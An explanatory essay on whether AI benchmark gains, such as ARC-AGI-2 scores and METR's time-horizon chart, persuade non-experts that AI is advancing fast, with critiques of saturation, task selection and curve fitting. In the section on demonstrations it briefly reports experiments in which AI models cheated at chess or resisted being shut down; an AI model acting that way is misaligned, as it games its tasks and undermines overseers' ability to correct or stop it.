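# Do benchmark gains persuade non-experts that AI is advancing quickly?

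## What a benchmark score measures, and what it would mean for one to persuade

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or visual puzzles. A benchmark gain is the rise in the best score between two dates or two models. AI developers, independent evaluators and campaigners often present such gains to the public as proof that AI is advancing fast. Most of the public are non-experts, meaning people without technical training in AI, including most voters, journalists, managers and legislators. Whether the gains persuade them is a separate question from whether AI is in fact advancing fast.

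Press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art for the public as well as for researchers, according to Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were cited by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release, so people following the announcements that year could not have compared scores on those benchmarks from one release to the next.

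### From puzzles to a percentage

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, this means cropping the picture to a framed area, resizing the coloured shapes and fitting them into holes of the same outline. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only things like counting and a basic sense of shape. An AI system's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

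Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether 40% is impressive, so test designers add a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 people from a wide range of occupations $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, and in that sense ordinary people can solve 100% of the final set. The average success rate per puzzle was 75%, and the rate pooled over all attempts was 66%. An AI system that scored 70% would therefore look better or worse than people depending on which of these figures the chart shows.

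Baselines vary even more between tests. For the original ARC-AGI, the early human baseline came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. The later ARC-AGI-3 compares models with humans on efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The same model can also get two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the test setup.

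In May 2025 the highest score by an AI system on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, so this was effectively zero. In December 2025 the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. ARC Prize's score table, *Results*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on 17 November 2026.

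Few benchmark gains are as steep, and the rise is real. But the designers chose puzzles to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the same o3 that scored 3% on them scored 53% on the original ARC-AGI, which has the same format. A non-expert who sees only the two endpoints could conclude that AI could not reason at all in the spring of 2025, which the 3% doesn't support.

### When the test runs out

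OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, about 55 points above the best commercial score of the previous December. The best score rose another 3.3 points over the next four months. It could have risen by at most 7.5, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had slowed.

Researchers call this saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top systems and are close to the highest level the test seems to allow. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is the difference expected from chance alone. The index equals 1 when the top five tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. In the standard error, they replace the number of tasks with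 its square root, which makes the index higher for the same gap.

Ten entries in ARC Prize's table share a score of 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI, so its index is exactly 1. On ARC-AGI-2, the top five entries scored between 93.8% and 95.8%. On a test of 100 tasks, that spread would give an index of about 0.96. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks met that threshold. As recently as February 2026, they listed ARC-AGI among the tests that were not yet saturated.

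Saturation is different from human-level performance. A benchmark can still distinguish between AI systems long after they pass the human baseline, as ARC-AGI-2 did above 75%. Systems can also cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. These distinctions matter for persuasion because a line that flattens near the top of a chart looks much the same whether AI has stopped improving or the test has no harder questions left.

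### Measuring progress in hours

Another way to present progress is the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained computer tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, but for some METR has to rely on estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR plots the agent's success rate against the human times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that starts near 100% for short tasks and drops towards zero for long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

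With human time on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The chance of success is then 50% on a two-hour task, 20% on an eight-hour task and 80% on a thirty-minute task. The same system has a time horizon of two hours or of half an hour, depending on the success rate one asks for.

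Hours sound more concrete than percentages, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, considers this approach the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. But it is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields, so the horizon doesn't cover everything a person could do in two hours. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

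A time horizon has no upper limit, but the set of tasks used to estimate it does. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because so few tasks were still hard enough to allow a precise estimate. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version adds far longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Statisticians and bloggers have questioned how literally to take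 the hours. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Four things a score might change

"Persuading" someone with a benchmark could mean at least four things. They might understand the score well enough to say what the system did. They might change their belief about AI's present ability. They might change their perceived pace, or how fast they think that ability is growing. Or they might feel more urgency and want sooner or stronger action, which researchers can measure through concern, support for policies or behaviour.

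Marta, an invented survey respondent, runs a garden centre. The survey shows her the ARC-AGI-2 scores for May 2025 and November 2026, with the dates, a sample puzzle and the human score of 75%.

| Outcome | Question | Marta's answer before | Marta's answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the score | What does 95.8% on this test mean? | "It's right 95.8% of the time" | "It solved 95.8% of these grid puzzles" |
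| Present ability | How does AI compare with most people on unfamiliar puzzles? | Worse | Better |
| Perceived pace | How fast are AI's abilities growing? | Slowly | Very fast |
| Urgency | When should the government act on AI? | Some time in the next ten years | Some time in the next ten years |

Marta can reasonably conclude from the scores that AI is advancing quickly without changing her view on government action. She may not see what coloured grids have to do with her business or her children. She may welcome fast progress, assume that somebody competent is already dealing with it, or care more about the local hospital. A researcher who asked her only about government action would report that the scores had no effect, while one who asked only how fast she thinks AI is advancing would report that they clearly persuaded her.

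Other combinations are just as possible. Someone who assumed that computers had always been good at puzzles would learn from the 3% score that they did very badly on this test eighteen months earlier. That person should then think AI is advancing faster than they had believed, without changing their view of its present ability. A respondent who sees only the 95.8% score has reason to think AI is more able, but little reason to change their view of how fast it is advancing. A frightening headline can make readers feel urgency even if they don't know what the test involved.

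Specialists disagree in a similar way. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, discusses two well-known forecasters in its review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Eli Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most mental work, was around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Someone can expect scores to rise sharply and still think AGI is far off, so a non-expert who reads the chart correctly may still agree with Erdil.

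### The state of the direct evidence

An information experiment could test this. Researchers would survey non-experts, tell a randomly chosen group about a real benchmark gain, and compare how fast that group and the others think AI is advancing. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this, whether with a leaderboard (a public ranking of AI systems by score), a time-horizon chart or a pair of test results.

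The nearest published experiment gave people dates instead of benchmark scores. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, ran a survey in March 2024 in which randomly chosen groups read different predictions of when AI would threaten jobs. Respondents who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. This result bears on how urgent the threat seems to people, but it leaves open whether a benchmark gain would change how fast they think AI is advancing, because respondents were told the timing, whereas people who see a rising score have to draw their own conclusions about it.

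Two registered trials may come closer. *Anticipating AI*, planned to run from July 2025 to September 2026, lists beliefs about technological progress as its subject, but its design and outcomes have been withheld so that participants cannot learn of them. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions. Its listed outcomes cover job prospects, income, taxation, regulation and willingness to learn new skills, but not the perceived pace of AI progress, so even a striking result would provide little evidence about that.

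The best evidence on how well people understand benchmark scores comes from those who choose AI systems for work. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners in the Dutch government, a group that can include policymakers as well as engineers. Interviewees widely regarded raw benchmark scores as impossible to interpret and struggled to relate them to their own use of a system. They also admitted that raw scores would tempt them to just pick the system with the highest one. A score can therefore influence a decision even when the person making it can't explain what the score means, which is a good reason to measure understanding and belief separately. Participants in *More than Marketing* (2024), also practitioners, repeatedly mentioned the gap between what a benchmark tests and what they needed a model to do. If people with a professional reason to study the scores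 have this trouble, Marta probably will too, though neither study included anyone like her.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Laboratory studies of how people generalise from an AI's successes and failures can show what they infer about its ability from a few results. Experiments on presentation test whether changing the format makes the same result seem bigger or smaller. Studies of live demonstrations or first-hand use provide a comparison with numbers alone. Survey experiments that give people other facts about AI can show how readily their concern and policy views change.

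Finally, some opinion surveys cover the period in which scores rose. For *Support for AI Development* (2024), a self-funded researcher has surveyed 11 new American adults every day since April 2024 about their support for further AI development. The published results run to May 2026, so they cover ARC-AGI-2's rise from 3% to more than 37.6%. But they don't distinguish people who saw that rise from people who had never heard of the test, and someone's support could fall because they think AI development is moving too fast or because a chatbot gave them bad advice.

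## Four views on showing the public benchmark gains

People who debate showing the public benchmark gains mostly agree that the scores have risen, but they disagree about what non-experts are missing. Some think the public can't see AI's progress unless someone charts it. Others would rather let people watch an AI at work. Some doubt that the public needs to be told, because many people already think AI is moving fast and still don't demand action. And some think benchmark scores are too unreliable to persuade people of much. One person can hold several of these views. METR, for example, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress, and its staff have also written some of the longest lists of reasons not to rely on it.

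### Making progress visible

Garrison Lovely (2025) argues in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that AI progress has become "increasingly illegible" rather than stalled. Lovely, a freelance journalist, had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of language models would disappoint, but later took that back. Everyday users were still using chatbots that couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry". Over roughly the same year, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 4.4% to about 72%. OpenAI reported that its o3 model beat human experts by nearly 20% on PhD-level science questions in their own fields. Most people never ask a chatbot such questions, so they had no way of noticing the improvement.

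The day after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Lovely found headlines in the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggesting that AI progress was slowing. Lovely feared that politicians and the public would ignore the progress because "they can't see the improvements first-hand", while AI companies kept working towards automating their own research.

METR has a similar purpose. Its founders set it up in 2023 to give the public and policymakers a credible outside view of the pace of progress, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. One METR staff member, speaking personally, said that AI companies already believe in recursive self-improvement, where AI models build better AI models, and are openly aiming for it, but that the public doesn't believe in it. The staff member thinks METR should tell the public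 what the companies believe, which is that recursive self-improvement could be technically feasible within a few years and that the trend towards it is fairly steady.

This explains why METR cares more about the rate of progress than about any one ability. Chris Painter, now its president, asks people to imagine a dashboard with a dial for each risk from AI, such as bioweapons or political manipulation. If one dial starts rising, people can work on that risk, but if the dial for AI's ability to improve itself rises, nobody can count on the others staying where they are. Someone who knows only what AI can do today would not see that the other risks could grow too.

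Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the New York Times that METR's evaluations had "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community". But the readers of METR's chart whom The Star describes in most detail are AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, who had good reason to look at it. It is not known how many voters have seen the chart or what they made of it.

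A chart meant to warn the public can also give AI companies a target. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons. METR has tried to limit this competition by publishing no leaderboard, not colouring the models by company and keeping many of its tasks private. The staff member who defended the project thought that some hype was unavoidable but that the benefits were much larger than the harm.

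### Letting people watch

Lovely's complaint that nobody sees the improvements first-hand also suggests showing people what AI can do. CivAI, a nonprofit, builds interactive demonstrations of deepfakes, phishing emails tailored to one victim, and similar threats, and shows them to officials. Palisade Research, known for experiments in which AI models cheated at chess or resisted being shut down, demonstrates dangerous capabilities to policymakers and the public. Both organisations stress concreteness. A legislator who watches software write a convincing fraudulent email about the legislator's own family can understand the capability without interpreting a benchmark percentage.

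A benchmark score is harder to interpret than a demonstration on familiar work. To draw a conclusion about the world from "95.8% on ARC-AGI-2", Marta, the garden-centre owner, has to know what the puzzles are like, how well people do on them, and why solving coloured grids is relevant to work she recognises. She can skip all of that if she watches an AI redo her spring planting schedule, and she is well placed to spot its mistakes.

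Demonstrations have weaknesses as evidence, though. The person giving one chooses the task, and Marta can't tell whether the AI would succeed nine times out of ten or just happened to succeed while she was watching. A single demonstration also shows what the AI can do now, but not how quickly it is improving. To judge that, Marta would need to see last year's system attempt the same schedule, and demonstrations rarely include the older system.

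### A public that already thinks AI is fast

Both remedies assume that people underestimate AI's progress. Polls have found for several years that many Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and someone who already thinks so would learn little from a chart of steep benchmark gains. On this view, people lack a reason to put AI ahead of rent or the local hospital, or a belief that anyone in government could do something useful about it. The best experimental support for this view so far comes from Anil Menon and Zhang, whose respondents were no more alarmed by an imminent threat to jobs than by a distant one.

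The time-horizon chart also offers some support. The Star reports that optimists used it to argue that artificial general intelligence is close, that people worried about AI safety used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and that company bosses changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. Partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, wrote in January 2026 that this was the exponential to bet on. These readers aren't a sample of the public, but they show that people who agree AI is advancing fast can want opposite responses, from slowing it down to funding it.

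Even Lovely doesn't expect better information to be enough. Lovely thought the United States was unlikely to move away from industry self-regulation without a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to motivate action.

A defender of the chart could answer that it doesn't need to rouse the whole public. METR also briefs policymakers and helps companies write their safety policies, and a few dozen well-informed officials might matter more than a small shift in a national poll. That seems right to me politically, but it doesn't show that charts persuade non-experts in general.

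### Scores that shouldn't persuade

Doubts about benchmarks predate the current charts. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender said benchmarks lack construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Google had been promoting models that could pass the US medical licensing exam. Bender wouldn't ask a language model a medical question, but could imagine doing so "if someone's presenting its score on this test as its credentials". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the same point about GPT-4 and the bar exam. Many people took the result to mean AI was about to replace lawyers, but answering bar exam questions isn't what lawyers do all day.

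AI systems have improved enormously since then, so the article is a poor guide to what they can do now. The worry about credentials is less dated because it concerns how readers interpret results. People know roughly what else a human who passes the bar exam can usually do, and they may assume that a machine that passes can do the same.

Saturation is a separate problem. Of the 29 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues found to be highly saturated, 14 had a saturation index of 0.9 or more, meaning that their top five systems scored almost the same. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age wasn't statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, which is surprising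 if scores rise mainly because models have memorised the answers. But only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The earlier gains are still real. If five systems tie at 98% on a test that every system failed three years ago, AI has improved greatly on that test, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can mean that AI has mastered the task. But a saturated test can no longer show how fast AI is improving, so researchers replace it with a harder one.

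Researchers choose the replacement benchmark because current AI does badly on it. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, says that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. He acknowledges that this could bias the selection. People who follow the headlines therefore see one score after another rise steeply from near zero, and hear much less about tasks on which AI has barely improved.

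### Fourteen tasks

METR designed the time horizon partly to escape this cycle, and its chart has drawn the most detailed criticism. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, pointed out that the leading models' horizons had been between one and four hours throughout 2025, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. Solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon considerably.

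A few tasks could greatly affect a model's estimated time horizon, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such tasks for safety reasons, in which case the estimate partly reflected company policy.

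METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, so a company could train its models on similar ones. It might do so without meaning to, because AI companies most want their models to improve at software and machine learning anyway.

A more technical complaint was that the exponential trend came from the method. Suppose a test has ten tasks, each twice as long as the one before, and a model can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. Each extra task a new model solves then doubles its horizon. If models gain one task every seven months, the score rises in a straight line from 10% to 20% to 30%, while the horizon doubles every seven months. One commenter on the post gave raw success rates of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's original estimates of their horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose by nine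 percentage points while the horizon roughly tripled.

A METR employee replied that the exponential trend appeared with other curves too, because the tasks' lengths were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' raw scores were rising at a roughly steady rate, and models consistently did worse on longer tasks. Another commenter re-estimated the horizons using only tasks close to each length and got a similar trend with wider margins of error. The post's author largely conceded the point about the curve. Refitting the data can't settle whether a tripled horizon means an AI is three times as capable, because that is a matter of interpretation.

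The shortage of tasks was a stronger objection, and METR didn't dispute it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. (These 14 are not the 14 one-to-four-hour tasks in the complaint.) The new set gave these estimates.

| Measure | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
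| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-5's 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| An early GPT-4 model's 50% horizon | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Growth looked faster with more tasks, so the trend wasn't a fluke of the original selection. But the old and new task sets overlap heavily, so this is a weaker check than an entirely new set would have been. Estimates for individual models moved a lot, and GPT-5's rose by 55% even though the model hadn't changed. On this evidence, it is much safer to tell the public that horizons have been doubling every few months than that a particular model can do three-and-a-half-hour tasks.

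By February 2026, a METR progress report already described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the newest models' results. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein insisted "extremely noisy" was meant literally as a description of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Measurement was still difficult in November, when Kinniment and colleagues wrote in their paper's title that capabilities are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

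### Has the curve bent?

An exponential and a curve that is about to flatten can look alike for years. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve is halfway to its ceiling. METR had placed any such point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, already in the past.

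Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or a typical miss of about 5 minutes against 18. As they acknowledge, the comparison favors the sigmoid. They fitted it to the horizons themselves, so a small percentage error on the newest model counts for more than a huge one on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues measured both curves' errors on the same points used to fit them.

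METR gives another reason to distrust such fits. The left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so if growth hasn't visibly slowed, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might slow. They treated a model's ability as the product of two components, the basic language model and the "reasoning" that developers have trained into models since late 2024:

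h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid. If one flattens as the next starts rising quickly, their product can keep growing almost exponentially until the last one flattens. In Ge and colleagues' fit, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component passes its own in June 2026. If this is right, extending METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart means assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time. Ge and colleagues called their forecast a plausible alternative and asked people to check it against later models.

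Later models don't fit the simple sigmoid well. METR's estimates on either side of June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so a curve halfway to its ceiling at that point should level off at around three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though its margin of error included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and the bottom of its range was above five hours.

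The two-component model is harder to reject, because its forecast and METR's were nearly the same until about July 2026. METR reported in its November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. This is evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, but it covers only a few months and uses a changed set of tasks. A slowdown in 2027 would still fit the general idea of staggered breakthroughs.

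### Whose hours, and which tasks

The chart's vertical axis measures human working time, so it depends on which people METR timed. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes this part of the method most strongly. Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task in its main task collection, many by the same people. METR recruited them largely through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with speed bonuses that only some could win. They also lacked context, and when METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

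If experts would need only one hour for a "five-hour" task, the chart makes AI look more capable than it is. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for someone who knows the job, and suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer instead. Its main defence is that this matters little for the trend, because dividing every human time by the same number lowers the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. With a doubling time of seven months, if the human times are 5 to 18 times too long, AI would reach any given task length about 16 to 29 months later than the chart shows.

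Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. Short tasks can't get much shorter, but an expert might save hours on a long one, so correcting the times would narrow the gap between short and long tasks and slow the apparent growth. Kwa answers in METR's note that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range large enough to outweigh even an error that grows with length. But he also passes on a colleague's warning that METR has only estimated times for most of the longer tasks, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Even in the enlarged set, METR had timed people on just five of the 31 longest tasks.

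The choice of tasks more seriously limits the chart's use for informing the public. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained computer problems that a program can mark. According to Witkin, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the original tasks. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

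Success on tests also doesn't translate directly into useful work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20%, so AI had become more useful, but by much less than the time horizon had grown.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a newer comparison using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations convert scores on a separate index of benchmarks into METR-style hours, so METR's measurements don't account for the whole gap. But people make this kind of conversion when they want to say what a new model can do before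 METR has tested it.

The Star notes that an article in MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to Newsroom America, the magazine blamed the complexity of the chart's measures. The misreadings Kwa lists include the ideas that a model with a ten-hour horizon is ready to take over everyone's ten-hour tasks, when some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work AI can automate. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus blames the social media posts that turned a finding about software into one about tasks in general. Witkin objects to METR's own summary too, which described the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". In Witkin's view, METR had measured only whether AI can sometimes complete contrived software tasks.

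METR's November 2026 update supports the critics on this point. Some of its new tasks call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The later data therefore count against those who expected the software trend to flatten by now, but support those who said it shouldn't stand for AI ability as a whole. A campaigner could honestly show the chart as evidence that AI is advancing quickly at checkable technical work, though an audience might not notice that the claim is limited to such work.

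### What would settle the argument

These positions differ over how non-experts think, so better benchmarks won't settle which is right. One disagreement is about what people infer from a result. Bender expects people to treat a score like a credential, so if Marta heard that a system scored well in programming, she would trust it with her accounts too. If people instead read scores narrowly, or judge AI by its silliest mistakes, Lovely has more reason to worry that they'll miss real progress.

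The way a result is presented might change how fast people think AI is advancing. A rise from 66% to 75% and a rise from 94 minutes to 289 can describe the same models. Campaigners would want to know which one makes progress seem faster, and so would anyone worried about misleading the public.

Lovely's argument also implies that public beliefs lag behind the scores. If people came to think AI was advancing faster while few of them had seen a benchmark, they must have been learning from something else, such as the news or the chatbot on their phone. Showing them a chart would then have less effect. The case for demonstrations would also be stronger, provided that watching an AI changes people's view of its progress more than a number does, and that the change lasts beyond the meeting.

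Suppose Marta sees the chart, understands it and concludes that AI is advancing very fast. Lovely hopes that she'll then want politicians to prepare, but the answers from Menon and Zhang's respondents suggest that she may feel no urgency and carry on as before.

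## How people judge an AI's general ability from single successes and failures

Most people hear about AI one result at a time. In the same week, Marta might read that an AI won a medal at a mathematics olympiad and that a chatbot miscounted the letters in a short word. Neither story is about garden centres, so she has to guess what each one implies about what else an AI can do.

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI's general ability much as they would judge a human's. People assume that tasks are hard or easy for AI if they are hard or easy for humans, which the paper calls human projection. Anyone who can win an olympiad medal can also count letters, so people who see an AI win a medal expect it to handle nearly everything easier. If they see it miscount letters, they expect it to fail at nearly everything harder.

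### Why the choice of task matters so much

The first part of Dreyfuss and Raux's two-part theory is an ordinary model of exams, in which a solver's chance of success rises with their ability in the subject and falls with the task's difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, because weak solvers also pass easy tasks, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, because strong solvers also fail hard ones. Testing organisations use models like this, known as item response theory, to estimate students' ability from their answers.

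The second part concerns which difficulty people have in mind:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and someone with a λ of 1 judges how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that people start from what they know about humans and adjust it using a vague impression of what is hard for AI. The vaguer the impression, the higher λ is, so non-experts should project human difficulty onto AI more than specialists do.

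Suppose Marta thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong AIs pass easy items 98% of the time and weak ones 70%. On hard items, the rates are 50% and 5%. She then sees the AI fail an easy item. Strong AIs do that 2% of the time and weak ones 30%, so by Bayes' rule her belief that this AI is strong falls from 50% to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) ≈ 6%

If she had seen it pass a hard item instead, her belief would have risen to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%.

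Now suppose that how hard an item is for people doesn't affect whether an AI passes it, and that strong AIs pass 90% of all items and weak ones 60%. The same events would then change her judgment of the AI's ability much less.

| What Marta sees | Belief in "strong" if human difficulty matters | Belief in "strong" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy item | 6% | 20% |
| Failure on a hard item | 34% | 20% |
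| Success on an easy item | 58% | 60% |
| Success on a hard item | 91% | 60% |

Her view of the AI's ability also affects how she expects it to do on other tasks. If human difficulty matters, she would initially give the AI a 27.5% chance of succeeding on a new hard item. That chance would fall to 8% after she saw it fail one easy item and rise to 46% after she saw it succeed on one hard item.

### A test with school mathematics

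To find out whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which an AI's mistakes didn't follow human difficulty. They gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults, and missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in its results.

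In December 2023 the researchers asked 911 people to estimate the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each of ten problems correctly. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. Participants also solved the problems themselves and earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. Neither group knew about the other, so participants had little reason to suspect that the study was comparing AI with humans.

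On average, participants expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, which was almost exactly its real score. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. For every ten-point rise in human difficulty, their predictions fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for people. The smaller fall for ChatGPT probably reflects a belief that machines are good at maths, because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people showed a similar fall of 3.5 points.

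Participants then predicted ChatGPT's answer to one more hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem that was either very easy or very hard for people, and revised their prediction. In Dreyfuss and Raux's regressions, success on a hard problem raised predictions by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Marta's invented pass rates imply gaps of 15 and 13 points for the same comparisons, so the example is about right for successes but exaggerates how much it matters which task the AI failed. The study's public registration, Raux (2023), *Human learning about AI performance*, lists both effects as predictions and is dated the day before the experiment was due to start.

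This experiment measured how well people expected the AI to do on the next maths problem, not how fast they thought AI was advancing. A single exam answer also differs greatly from a benchmark score, which averages over many answers.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested only one AI, ChatGPT 3.5. They showed that human difficulty was a poor guide to which questions it would miss, but human difficulty could still be a good guide to which of two AIs is better. METR's time-horizon curve is itself an item response model, with human working time as difficulty and the time horizon as ability, and it works reasonably well on METR's software tasks. Marta would be right to treat success on a programming job that takes a person eight hours as better evidence of a strong AI than success on one that takes five minutes.

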